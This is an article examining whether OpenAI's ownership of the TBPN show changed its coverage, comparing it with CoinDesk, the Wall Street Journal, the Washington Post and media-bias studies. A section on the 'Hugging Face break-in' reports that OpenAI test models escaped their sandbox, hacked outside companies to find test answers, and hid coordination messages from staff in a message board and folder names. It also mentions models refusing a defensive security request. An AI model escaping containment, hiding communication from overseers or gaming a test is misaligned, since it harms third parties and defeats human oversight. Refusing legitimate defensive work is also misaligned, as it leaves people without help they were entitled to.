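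Smaller competitors kept coming on the show, probably because startups need the attention more than Google does. Amjad Masad, whose company Replit sells AI tools for building software, appeared on 29 July. Scott Wu of Cognition appeared on the same day as Brockman, although Cognition's coding product competes with Codex and the company was no longer a sponsor.

Axios had also suggested that the show might fill up with OpenAI's partners and investors. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, came in July, and an Nvidia vice president came twice. Both companies supply OpenAI. But most guests were the kind TBPN had always booked, including founders with new funding and executives from sponsors such as Ramp, Shopify and Figma. Several guests were journalists, including John Gruber of Daring Fireball, a critic of the deal. The published summary of his interview is about Apple and does not mention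 the purchase.

It is harder to say whether the absence of the big rivals was new, because nobody seems to have published how often their people appeared before the sale. Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella had both been on the show by then, but guests like them never appeared every day. In late March, about a week before the sale, TBPN listed eight guests for an episode from the Hill & Valley conference, and none of them worked for the five companies. If someone from those companies used to appear in one episode out of twenty, or about once a month, a run of 32 episodes without one would happen by chance nearly one time in five. If the earlier rate was one episode in five, such a run would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

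The record also stops around the time of Meta's annual event, which is usually in the second half of September. TBPN had interviewed Zuckerberg at an earlier one, and if it did so again in 2026, that would answer Axios' question, at least for Meta. No rival is known to have turned down an invitation, and the hosts may have sent fewer invitations.

The show's publicity is an unreliable guide to its recent guests. In February, the text accompanying TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* with Altman listed Zuckerberg, Altman, Mark Cuban and Nadella as "recently featured". In September, Coogan and Hays still described the same four men as recent guests.

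### How much time OpenAI's troubles got

The show still covered bad news about OpenAI over the summer. In July, Apple sued OpenAI, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Coogan and Hays gave each story the first and longest segment of the day. The chapter times allow a rough count of the segments that were plainly about OpenAI.

| Date | Subject | Length |
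|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI | 25 minutes |
| 22 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | 16 minutes |
| 4 August | Apple's lawsuit, continued | 4 minutes |
| 6 August | New details of the break-in | 9 minutes |
| 15 July | OpenAI's first device | 4 minutes |
| 3 August | Astra's results in mathematics | 5 minutes |
| 7 August | OpenAI's device, continued | 8 minutes |
| 31 August | OpenAI's Jalapeño chip | 8 minutes |
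| 4 September | Reactions to Astra | 21 minutes |
| 8 September | Reactions to Astra, continued | 12 minutes |

The show spent a little under an hour on the lawsuit and the break-in combined, and a little under an hour on OpenAI's products and research. The table leaves out Brockman's interview and a 14-minute discussion of the mathematics on the same day, so the real balance was more favorable to OpenAI. But the show didn't hide the bad stories. It spent less time on trouble at Anthropic, with about eight minutes on a researcher who quit over the dangers of AI and fifteen on a segment called "Cami Clark's Anthropic Influence".

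The hosts did not heavily promote every OpenAI launch either. When GPT-5.5 came out three weeks after the sale, Coogan and Hays gave it a segment of about one minute, though they may have said more about it while discussing posts on X afterwards.

Airtime is a crude measure, since friendly coverage can help a company more than silence. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, was on the show the day it discussed Apple's lawsuit, so the hosts at least had an outsider available. The chapter heading on 4 August was "Apple Escalates OpenAI Lawsuit", while the half-hour digest of the same episode was titled "OpenAI Hits Back at Apple Over Lawsuit". The digest's title makes OpenAI sound stronger, but a producer could just as easily have chosen it for the livelier verb.

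Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI would have been a more personal test for Coogan, because he and Altman are longtime friends. Coogan says he and Hays brought in Mike Isaac for a trial, presumably this one. No transcript of that coverage has turned up, so Coogan's account is the only evidence of how they handled it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second big story is much better documented. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a closed-off test environment, but they found a previously unknown software flaw and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers.

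TBPN's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026), the half-hour digest of its 22 July show, includes most of what the hosts said about the incident that day. Coogan explained it clearly and included some embarrassing details. Hugging Face had asked leading American models for help in defending itself, but they refused because the request looked like hacking, so it turned to a Chinese model. He also read out advice from Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who thought OpenAI might have prevented the escape by first having its models look for flaws in its own systems.

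Coogan then argued with Tyler, a TBPN team member who often speaks on air. Tyler, who was kinder to OpenAI, said the test was about hacking and the instructions had told the models to use exploits, so this was not a case of a model failing a math problem and deciding to rob someone. He compared it to a school exam with "cheat on this test" printed at the top. Coogan answered that a fighter may punch his opponent but not the referee. He said OpenAI should at the very least have told the models to stay in the sandbox, and he thought it was reasonable to say that the model "went too far".

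This reverses the pattern of November 2025, when Hays criticized OpenAI's finances and Coogan was more forgiving. Hays said little this time, perhaps because he knows more about lending than about computer security. He joked about programming calculators at school, and his one real point was that a five-year-old who hacked the Federal Reserve on request would still be impressive. The following day's discussion would be a better place to look for the kind of criticism he made in November, because the digest's title included a closely related subject, OpenAI's plan to spend $750 billion on cloud computing. But Coogan and Hays published only the title, which doesn't indicate what he said.

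The argument on 22 July was nearly all about whether the models had done something their makers did not want. The hosts spent much less time on OpenAI's conduct, such as how it had failed to notice, or what it owed Hugging Face. Tyler pointed out that nobody had seen the full instructions yet and that detailed reports were due within a week or two, which was a fair reason not to be too sure.

Both hosts also praised Codex. During the calculator jokes, Hays said that almost anyone could now build any software with it. Coogan said Codex had been "very, very careful" when he asked it to send him a text message, and only then conceded that misbehaving agents were a risk. His experience with a finished product has little bearing on an experimental model with its safeguards off. Neither host said during the half hour that OpenAI owned the show.

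That omission looks worse because, a few minutes later, Hays told viewers that when a venture capitalist has an opinion on AI, they should first go to the firm's portfolio page and "understand their biases". That is good advice, and a viewer who applied it to Hays would have found Simo's announcement of the purchase.

The longer version of the same show, TBPN's *HackingFace, White House $5B AI Science Bet, Travis Kalanick Joins* (2026), includes the same debate, interrupted by a Shopify advertisement. The guests that day included Jason Fried, co-founder of the software company 37signals, and Travis Kalanick, co-founder of Uber, but no one from OpenAI or Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had been on TBPN before the sale, but he is not among the guests the hosts named that summer, even on 3 September, when they spent more than ten minutes on Nvidia's purchase of his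 company.

Other outlets kept pursuing the story. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune on 24 July, reported that people in the industry wanted a fuller explanation. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's long account with OpenAI's short one. This was at least half of what Tyler had been waiting for, yet none of TBPN's chapter headings from 28 to 31 July mentions it. The hosts might have mentioned it while reading posts from X, and they had other big news that week, including the collapse of a well-known AI hedge fund. Still, their next segment on the break-in didn't come until 6 August, after a talk by an OpenAI employee.

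Coogan's report on that talk, in TBPN's *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged* (2026), is the best evidence in the hosts' favor, because an owner's publicist would have cut most of it. Michael Dalton of OpenAI had spoken at Black Hat, a security conference, and Coogan worked mainly from Wired's article about it. He told viewers that OpenAI's agents had built a message board inside one of its software systems, where they swapped tips and divided up the work of getting out. They did this for months, "completely unnoticed by the humans running OpenAI". Staff wiped the system, but within days the agents were passing messages again by putting them in folder names.

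The tone was light, though. Coogan said the agents just wanted to chat and perhaps needed a water cooler. Hays, who again contributed mostly jokes, read out a post saying the agent was "on a world tour". Coogan ended by wishing good luck to everyone working on the problem. He again didn't mention that OpenAI owned the show.

Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) covered the same talk as a story about a company in trouble. It named four other services that OpenAI's agents had hacked, which Coogan had mentioned only as "and other companies", and noted how often OpenAI's speakers said the AI had done something the company "did not intend". But it also reported that many people were praising OpenAI for its candor, and that Anthropic had since found three similar cases of its own.

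### The Columbia Journalism Review's judgment

The most prominent assessment of the show since the spring is Kyle Paoletta's *Autonomous Agents*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in December 2026. It covers a group of podcasts that AI insiders make for one another. Paoletta wrote that TBPN's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want, which is to shape regulation to suit themselves. He found this "hardly surprising", since OpenAI had bought the show for more than $100 million.

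Paoletta cited a remark by Hays as an example of insiders treating the Hugging Face break-in as good for business. Hays said on the show, "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem." Meanwhile, politicians of both parties called for investigations after the break-in, and a September Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of people wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if it slowed them down.

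The remark shows how Hays thinks, but it is not very good evidence of OpenAI's influence. He has always looked at news as a businessman, and security firms like CrowdStrike, one of the show's sponsors, stood to gain most from a scare about hacking. OpenAI would probably have preferred less fear.

Paoletta's own comparisons also weaken the link between TBPN's tone and its ownership. He described the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast run by four venture capitalists, wondering aloud whether a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI was part of a "psyop". He also described the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likening the agents' message board to the army that Philip II of Macedon built. OpenAI owns neither show. If people OpenAI doesn't pay were at least as relaxed about the break-in, its ownership of TBPN isn't needed to explain the show's tone. Paoletta also named Anthropic alongside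 OpenAI, so his complaint is that Coogan and Hays favor the industry as a whole, which they already did in 2025.

The show's record on regulation is more mixed than Paoletta allowed. The 22 July show opened with "Regulate Me", a song the hosts had made with an AI music generator and jokingly presented as a leak from the heads of the AI labs. Its singer has built something too powerful and begs Washington to step in. Coogan and Hays were mocking the position that Paoletta thought they shared. A cynic could reply that mocking calls for regulation also suits OpenAI, at least when Lehane's team is opposing a state bill.

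### Format, staff and marketing work

The show has kept its hosts, its name and its mixture of news and interviews, but its episodes may have become shorter. On the day of the sale Coogan promised three hours every day, and in mid-May TBPN was still starting an interview just before the three-hour mark. The ten full episodes from 14 to 29 July ran for between an hour and three quarters and two hours and forty minutes, averaging about two and a quarter hours. There was no full episode on two Fridays in July, and the hosts took the second half of August off. Summer holidays could account for much of this, and the published recordings may leave out breaks in the broadcast. Another possible reason is that the hosts now have marketing work to do in the afternoon.

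There are no reports of people leaving or joining TBPN since April. The latest audience figures are from around the time of the sale, so it isn't yet known whether the show has lost viewers since.

Most of what is known about the marketing work concerns Codex, and some of that work happens on the show itself. In the notes to *Robot Bans, Zuck Op-Ed, eBay Settles*, the full episode of 29 July, TBPN thanks ten outside sponsors and then Codex, with a link to OpenAI's website, for making the show possible. Readers can tell from this that OpenAI pays for something, but the list makes the show's owner look like one advertiser among many. The digests leave out even the Codex credit. In the notes to *U.S. AI Execs Warn as China’s AI Push Grows* (2026), a digest from 21 July, TBPN thanks only the ten outside sponsors. The standard show description included with every episode did not mention OpenAI's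 ownership either.

Simo, one of the two executives who vouched for the show's independence in April, has left. No one has reported that the other, Lehane, has left or that someone else now oversees TBPN, but that doesn't confirm he is still in charge of it. A new boss would not have made the promise personally and might find it odd to have inherited the show.

### What a proper comparison would look like

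Transcripts from two days in July and August and a summer of chapter headings are too little evidence to tell whether the sale changed the show. Counting titles is especially unreliable because podcast directories can list the same episode under different ones. One directory lists the digest from 14 August as "Anthropic Drama, Tesla's Roadster, The Mansion Section", while another gives it a title that does not mention Anthropic.

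A better study would randomly sample episodes from the six months before the sale and the six months after. Researchers would record each guest's employer. Two people, working separately from transcripts with the dates removed, would then score every discussion of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for how critical it was and whether the hosts mentioned who owned the show.

They would also need a similar show that OpenAI does not own, because OpenAI had a much worse summer than winter and any honest program would have become more critical. The Information's live show TITV is a reasonable candidate. It publishes its guests and subjects, and a May episode, *SpaceXAI Exodus, OpenAI’s Apple Partnership Sours* (2026), covered companies that TBPN discusses every week. TITV relies more on its own reporters, so it was probably tougher from the start, but the comparison would measure how much each show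 changed. As an invented example, if the share of OpenAI segments that were critical fell from 40% to 30% on TBPN and rose from 50% to 65% on TITV, the estimated effect of the sale would be a drop of about 25 percentage points, the 10 that TBPN lost plus the 15 it might have been expected to gain.

Transcripts would not show which stories the hosts left out. To find them, someone would have to list the main OpenAI stories from other outlets and check how many minutes TBPN gave each one. That list would include Hugging Face's July report and the calls for OpenAI to disclose more. The study should also score the two hosts separately, since an average could hide Hays going quiet about OpenAI while Coogan became more willing to criticize it.

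## What happened to coverage at other outlets owned by companies

Eight months is a short time to judge a new owner. Other companies have owned outlets for much longer, and several promised independence in terms much like OpenAI's. OpenAI also had some older examples of its own.

### The precedents OpenAI chose

The Slop, a site that calls itself an AI newsroom, reported that OpenAI used its newsletter, The Prompt, to compare the purchase to ABC and NBC operating inside large conglomerates and to Microsoft's role in creating MSNBC. Lehane gave CNN similar examples, including Westinghouse Electric's ownership of CBS. Gold and Stelter, who interviewed him, noted that RCA created NBC in 1926 partly to sell radios.

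Outlets owned by these companies seldom had to discuss their owners, whereas Coogan and Hays talk about OpenAI nearly every day. RCA needed programs that would make people want a radio, and a concert or a comedy could do that without mentioning RCA. MSNBC had to cover Microsoft's antitrust trial in the late 1990s, but most of its news had nothing to do with software.

In 1998, two years after Disney took over ABC, ABC News dropped an investigative report about hiring and safety at Disney World. ABC said it had rejected the report on editorial grounds. Shortly before, Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, had told a radio interviewer that he would prefer ABC not to cover Disney. Disney could have influenced the decision without giving an order, because Eisner's preference was already public.

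A better comparison is General Electric Theater, which NPR mentioned in the report carried by Michigan Public. General Electric sponsored the program in the 1950s, and Ronald Reagan hosted it. Like Coogan and Hays, Reagan had a second job with the company, touring its factories and giving speeches. In his memoir *Where's the Rest of Me?* (1965), he wrote that he used the speeches to attack the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency and large General Electric customer. The company's chairman refused to silence him. When Reagan heard about the problem, he telephoned the chairman and offered to leave the agency out. The chairman said this would make his job easier, and Reagan cut the passage.

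By Reagan's account, General Electric respected his freedom to speak throughout. He still dropped the criticism, censoring himself because he liked his employer and wanted to be helpful.

Speaking to Semafor, Lehane used X, Elon Musk's platform, to illustrate how corporate ownership can affect a media outlet, and presented an independent TBPN as the alternative. That difference depends on OpenAI keeping its promise of independence, so the more useful comparisons are with buyers who made the same kind of promise and then had a reason to break it.

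### CoinDesk and the banana

CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, resembles TBPN more closely than any television network does, because it is a trade outlet bought by a company from the industry it covers. In November 2022 it published a suspicious balance sheet from Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which led to the collapse of his exchange, FTX. The market slump that followed damaged CoinDesk's then-parent, Digital Currency Group, and CoinDesk kept reporting on the parent's lawsuits and bankruptcies, according to Schwartz (2024), in *Bullish paid close to $75 million to acquire CoinDesk*. CoinDesk also laid off nearly half its editorial staff because of the slump, and the parent put the site up for sale.

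Bullish, a crypto exchange run by former New York Stock Exchange president Tom Farley, announced in November 2023 that it had bought CoinDesk. It said CoinDesk would operate as an independent subsidiary under its existing managers, and Farley expressed "unwavering support" for its journalistic independence (Bullish, 2023). CoinDesk also named Matt Murray, a former editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, as chair of an editorial committee that would protect this independence. OpenAI has announced nothing comparable for TBPN, so CoinDesk had the stronger formal safeguard.

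Bullish went back on its commitment about managers in less than three months. In February 2024 it forced out the chief executive, Kevin Worth, and several others, and replaced Worth with Sara Stratoberdha, its former head of business development, who had never worked in media. CoinDesk's journalists were not especially alarmed. One told Schwartz that revenue had been poor and few people would cry over the changes. The journalist also felt "cautious optimism", partly because Bullish had kept the editor-in-chief, Kevin Reynolds.

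In early December, CoinDesk removed an article about Justin Sun, the billionaire founder of the blockchain company Tron, a major sponsor of CoinDesk's conferences. Sun had paid $6.2 million at Sotheby's for an artwork consisting of a real banana, then eaten it in front of an audience. The article covered the event and mentioned that US regulators had charged him with fraud, which he was contesting. Sun's team complained about the tone, and Bullish, CoinDesk's new owner, told the editors to take the article down, according to Schwartz (2024), in *Billionaire Justin Sun allegedly pushed CoinDesk’s new owners to remove banana article*. The editors removed it without the usual retraction notice, but a copy survived on Yahoo News.

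Murray turned out to be the committee's only member. He had also been running the Washington Post's newsroom since June. He resigned from CoinDesk after staff confronted Farley and Stratoberdha at a meeting. Schwartz (2024) reports in *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy* that four days later Bullish dismissed Reynolds and his two deputies, one of whom oversaw ethics and standards.

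Stratoberdha told the staff that the dismissals were meant to cut costs and raise "productivity". This may be partly true, since CoinDesk had money problems. But she also said she planned no more layoffs, and it would be a strange coincidence if cost-cutting removed only the three most senior editors, about two weeks after an argument about their independence. Whatever the reason for the firings, Bullish broke the promise when it ordered editors to delete an article that appeared to be accurate.

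The remaining journalists wrote to Farley that the committee had been "all for show", that Bullish executives now heavily influenced what they published, and that Bullish had fully absorbed the supposedly independent subsidiary (Roush, 2024, *Upset CoinDesk staffers send letter to owner*). Yet CoinDesk still told readers in its ethics policy, last updated that same month, that it had an editorial committee and that no Bullish executive was involved in editorial decisions (CoinDesk, 2024).

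Under one useful rule in the policy, CoinDesk puts a note about its owner at the bottom of every article and a more prominent one in any article that mentions Bullish. TBPN could easily do something similar if its hosts mentioned their employer whenever they discussed OpenAI. These notices help the audience judge the coverage, but they did not help Reynolds and his deputies. The policy also let journalists receive options on Bullish shares, which would give them a personal stake in the exchange's success.

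Sun was a customer of the conference business, and his complaint about the banana article reached the newsroom through Bullish, the owner, even though the article wasn't about Bullish. OpenAI has many more such relationships than Bullish did, with chipmakers, cloud companies and large business customers. An angry executive at one of them could call Lehane about something Hays had said, and OpenAI might want to please that executive even if it didn't mind a joke about itself. Viewers might not look for this kind of influence, because most discussion of TBPN's independence has concerned what the hosts say about OpenAI.

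The timing at CoinDesk should also make people cautious about drawing conclusions from TBPN's first eight months. Eight months after buying CoinDesk, Bullish had replaced the managers, but Reynolds was still in charge and no one had reported any interference with an article. An observer could reasonably have concluded that Bullish was keeping its promise. Bullish fired Reynolds thirteen months after it announced the purchase, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI is now.

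Bullish still owns CoinDesk. In December 2025, it put Jay Yarow, a former executive editor of CNBC's digital operation, in charge of CoinDesk's media and events business (Bullish, 2025). He has far more news experience than Stratoberdha had, but his appointment doesn't restore the committee.

### The special committee at the Wall Street Journal

Murray would have known a much stronger arrangement from his old job at The Wall Street Journal. The Bancroft family had controlled the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, for a century. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought the company in 2007, the family insisted on a special committee to protect the editors.

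The family had reason to want a good contract. News Corp had created a similar body when it bought the Times of London, but Harold Evans, a former editor of the paper, said it had not stopped Murdoch from exerting influence, according to International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors*.

News Corp signed an agreement that set up a permanent committee of five people with no ties to the company, the Murdochs or the Bancrofts. The members choose their own successors, and News Corp may not unreasonably reject them. The committee must approve the appointment or removal of the Journal's managing editor and editorial page editor, and originally also of the top editor at Dow Jones Newswires. It must also approve changes that might push one of them out, such as a large pay cut, a move to another city or different duties. The managing editor has authority over all news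 decisions, and the editorial page editor has final authority over the paper's opinions. Editors can appeal to the committee, whose decisions are binding and which can publish its findings in the Journal.

News Corp has to discuss departmental budgets with the editors, but it makes the final decision. So even this long and careful contract left the owner free to underfund a newsroom. Budget control is also one of the main gaps in what OpenAI and TBPN have disclosed.

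Marcus Brauchli, the first managing editor to need the committee's protection, left within months of the takeover. Murdoch had installed a new publisher, Robert Thomson, above him. Brauchli told the committee that News Corp had approached him in April 2008 and said it wanted a change, according to *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned*, a Reuters report published by NBC News. Two weeks later he resigned and agreed to become a News Corp consultant. Murdoch telephoned the committee's members on 21 April, too late for them to approve the change.

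The committee complained that learning of Brauchli's resignation afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". But it saw no practical way to "unresign" him, according to the statement quoted in CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008). The contract covered removing an editor but did not clearly cover an editor who agreed to leave.

Dean Starkman, who covered the business press for Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), thought the members had given up too easily. In CJR's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008), he argued that Thomson's arrival had already changed Brauchli's job so much that the committee could have stepped in months earlier. The committee could hire its own lawyers and investigators, and each member received $100,000 a year. He also argued that the members owed their duty to the newspaper and its readers, so Brauchli's consent should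 not have settled the matter.

Brauchli said that the new management had "scrupulously" avoided imposing political or business views on the coverage. He may have meant it, but he was about to start working for News Corp. If he was right, Murdoch had broken the spirit of the agreement so that he could choose his own editor, but had not yet interfered with any particular story.

The same thing could happen even more easily at TBPN. OpenAI could tell Coogan and Hays that it wanted new hosts, offer them a generous payment, and announce that they were moving on to other projects. The two hosts would probably have to keep the terms secret, and there would be no committee to complain.

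The Journal's committee approved Thomson as Brauchli's successor, but it learned from its embarrassment. Later in 2008 it obtained amendments that required News Corp to give timely notice of changes and to get approval before taking steps that might lead to an editor's removal, Talking Biz News reported. The amendments protected whoever did the editors' work, so the company could not get around the agreement by renaming a job.

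The next change of editor went more smoothly. The Dow Jones Special Committee (2012) said it had several weeks to consult people before it approved Gerard Baker as Thomson's successor. A year earlier, during the phone-hacking scandal at News Corp's British newspapers, the committee said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at the Journal, according to Insurance Journal (2011). News Corp still needed the committee's approval to appoint the two top editors in March 2026, according to Business Wire.

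The best evidence that the Journal could still publish against Murdoch's interests is its 2015 exposé of Theranos, a blood-testing company in which he had personally invested about $125 million. John Carreyrou, who reported the story, wrote in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, repeatedly asked Murdoch to stop it, and that he refused and said he trusted the paper's editors. Murdoch lost nearly all of his investment.

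It is hard to know how much credit the committee deserves, because Murdoch may have decided that killing an important investigation would be wrong, or that news of it would leak and embarrass him. Carreyrou also worked for a large newspaper with lawyers, experienced editors and a long history of publishing damaging stories about companies. TBPN does no investigations, so if its hosts drop a subject, there is usually no half-finished story, and no angry reporter to reveal what happened.

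### The Washington Post

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post with his own money in 2013 and had no committee to deal with. He told the staff the paper would continue to serve its readers rather than its owner's private interests, and for years he seems to have meant it. He paid for more journalists and kept some distance from editorial decisions, according to Post Alley's *OpenAI Buys a Media Company*. Martin Baron, who edited the Post until 2021, said Bezos did not interfere with its news coverage.

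In October 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, the Post's publisher, William Lewis, announced that the paper would no longer endorse presidential candidates. Its editorial writers had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. The Post's reporters wrote that Bezos had made the decision. On the day of the announcement, executives from his rocket company, Blue Origin, met Donald Trump. Bezos wrote that he had not known about the meeting in advance and had made no deal. He argued that endorsements make readers think a newspaper is biased, but admitted that he should have made the change earlier.

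The following January, the cartoonist Ann Telnaes resigned after the Post rejected her drawing of Bezos and other technology billionaires offering bags of money to a statue of Trump. Her editor, David Shipley, said he had turned it down because the paper had already run a column on the subject and had another planned. Shipley decided to leave the paper in February, when Bezos announced that the opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets every day and leave opposing views on those subjects to other publications.

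American newspaper owners have traditionally had more say over opinion pages than over news, so Bezos's supporters could argue that he was using an ordinary right. His own reporters revealed his role in the endorsement decision, which suggests that the newsroom was still free to embarrass him. But the Journal's contract gives the editorial page editor the final decision on the paper's positions, so an owner who gave the same orders there would have broken it.

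The Post's opinion section is also a better comparison for TBPN than the Post's newsroom, because Coogan and Hays have no separate news staff who could still report on OpenAI if it took control of their commentary.

More than 200,000 readers canceled their digital subscriptions within three days of the endorsement decision, NPR reported. This supports OpenAI's stated reason for keeping its promise, which is that an audience will notice obvious control and leave. But the cancellations did not change Bezos's mind, and four months later he went further. He could afford the loss, as OpenAI could if TBPN's audience shrank. TBPN's viewers also have no subscription to cancel, so a protest would be slower and much harder to see.

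Jeff Bezos had kept a reasonable distance from The Washington Post for about a decade. The paper's record suggests that an owner's purely personal promise can last a long time and then fail when the owner's circumstances or opinions change. OpenAI at least put its promise in a contract.

### Outlets that companies bought for marketing

Penn Entertainment, a casino company, bought Barstool Sports, a comedy and sports site, mainly to attract customers to its betting business. The purchase happened in stages, and Penn had paid about $550 million by early 2023. That May, Barstool host Ben Mintz said a racial slur while reading rap lyrics aloud on a live stream. He apologized, and Barstool's founder, Dave Portnoy, wanted to keep him, but Penn fired him. In August, Penn made a betting deal with ESPN and sold Barstool back to Portnoy for one dollar. Portnoy then rehired Mintz.

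Many employers would have fired someone for this, and Mintz had not criticized Penn. But the fact that the broadcast was live did not protect him after it ended. Penn needed licenses from state gambling regulators, which gave it reasons to worry about a joke or careless remark that Barstool did not have when it was independent. OpenAI is trying to influence AI laws and sell shares to the public, so it has similar reasons to worry about what its employees say on a live show.

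The resale is a mildly hopeful precedent for Coogan and Hays. Penn gave up on Barstool because Penn's marketing plan had changed, and Portnoy, the founder, got back both the company and his freedom to run it. OpenAI might someday return TBPN to its hosts to avoid the embarrassment of closing it. The hosts would then need to rebuild the advertising business, with a much smaller audience to offer advertisers than Portnoy had.

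Robinhood, the stock-trading app, bought the financial newsletter MarketSnacks in 2019 and renamed it Robinhood Snacks, which made its ownership clear to readers. It launched a separate media business, Sherwood, in 2023, according to Axios. Andreessen Horowitz started its own publication, Future, in 2021, but it was short-lived, according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public. A company can close an outlet like these because it finds a better use for the money, even without a dispute over editorial independence.

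### What researchers have measured

The cases of CoinDesk, the Journal and the Post are well known partly because something went wrong. Hardly anyone writes about owners who leave their journalists alone. These cases therefore show that owners sometimes interfere, but not how often. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing large numbers of articles, reviews and broadcasts.

Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman's *Corporate Ownership and News Bias* (2000) compared how newspapers covered a proposal to let companies own more television stations, which Congress was considering as part of the 1996 Telecommunications Act. Some of the newspapers belonged to companies with large television businesses that stood to gain, and others did not. Coverage differed substantially between the two groups, in line with their owners' financial interests. The papers whose owners stood to gain paid less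 attention to the drawbacks.

This comes close to the worry about TBPN and AI regulation, but Gilens and Hertzman did not observe the same newspaper before and after it acquired a television owner. Papers that belong to television companies may differ from other papers in ways such as size, politics and the kind of editors they hire, so some of the difference in coverage might have existed anyway.

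Stefano DellaVigna and Johannes Hermle found almost the opposite in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (2017). They studied film reviews in outlets owned by News Corp, which also owned the studio 20th Century Fox, and by Time Warner, which also owned Warner Bros. Using data that included about half a million reviews, they checked whether critics at these outlets liked each film from their sister studio more than other critics did. They then compared this gap with the gap for similar films from other studios, because a critic at Time might just enjoy the sort of film that Warner Bros. makes.

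The study found no evidence that critics favored films from their outlet's owner. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a bias as small as one extra star out of four for every thirteen films. The outlets also did not seem to skip the owner's bad films. The study included The Wall Street Journal among its News Corp outlets, so the result also counts in favor of the paper's record under Murdoch.

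*Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, examines a group of local television stations bought in 2017 by Sinclair, a broadcasting company known for its conservative politics. The paper uses transcripts from 743 stations to compare changes at the purchased stations with changes at other stations in the same cities. After the purchase, coverage of national politics rose by about a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics, and the language of the broadcasts moved to the right. The stations lost only a few viewers.

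This is the strongest of the three designs for judging the effect of a purchase. Both groups of stations covered the same cities during the same months, so a busy period for national news would have affected them all. But the design does not measure favoritism toward the owner. Sinclair wanted a particular kind of political news and could save money by producing segments centrally, and it did not buy the stations to win praise for itself.

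*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen, found that US newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, especially when the recalls were more serious. TBPN's sponsors may have had a similar effect on the show before the sale.

### Why the results differ

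Film critics may have stayed impartial because bias would have been easy to spot and not worth much. Dozens of critics review the same film in the same week, and readers can see the film and decide who was right. A critic who praised every Fox film would soon look foolish, while one kind review would add little to the studio's income. DellaVigna and Hermle thought outlets' concern for their reputations explained the result.

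The Telecommunications Act was different on both counts, because the new rules could be worth a great deal to a television company and few readers would know that their newspaper had left out an objection. Car recalls are similar, since the owner of a defective car cannot easily tell how many articles about its recall the local paper would have published if the manufacturer had bought fewer advertisements.

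If this explanation is right, TBPN should be fairly reliable about OpenAI's products and less reliable about its politics. When OpenAI releases a model, many of the show's viewers try it the same day and independent testers compare it with Claude and Gemini, so Coogan and Hays would lose respect if they praised a model that plainly did not work. But if Lehane's team is fighting a state AI bill and the hosts never invite anyone who supports it, most viewers will not notice. Most would also not notice one-sided coverage of loan guarantees for AI chips, which Hays strongly criticized in 2025.

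Coogan and Hays also help sell OpenAI's products, whereas Time's critics did not advise Warner Bros. on how to attract audiences. The hosts' comments on coding tools may therefore be less reliable than the film study would suggest.

Another important difference is that Sinclair could send finished segments to its stations and tell them to air them, while OpenAI has promised not to direct TBPN. The Sinclair result suggests that most of the audience will stay when an owner actively uses its power. It is a good estimate of what can happen in that case, but a poor one for an owner that doesn't interfere.

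All these studies also measure averages across many outlets and employees. A newspaper group has hundreds of editors, only some of whom will resist pressure. TBPN has two hosts, so its coverage could depend heavily on whether Hays is willing to challenge his employer on a given day.
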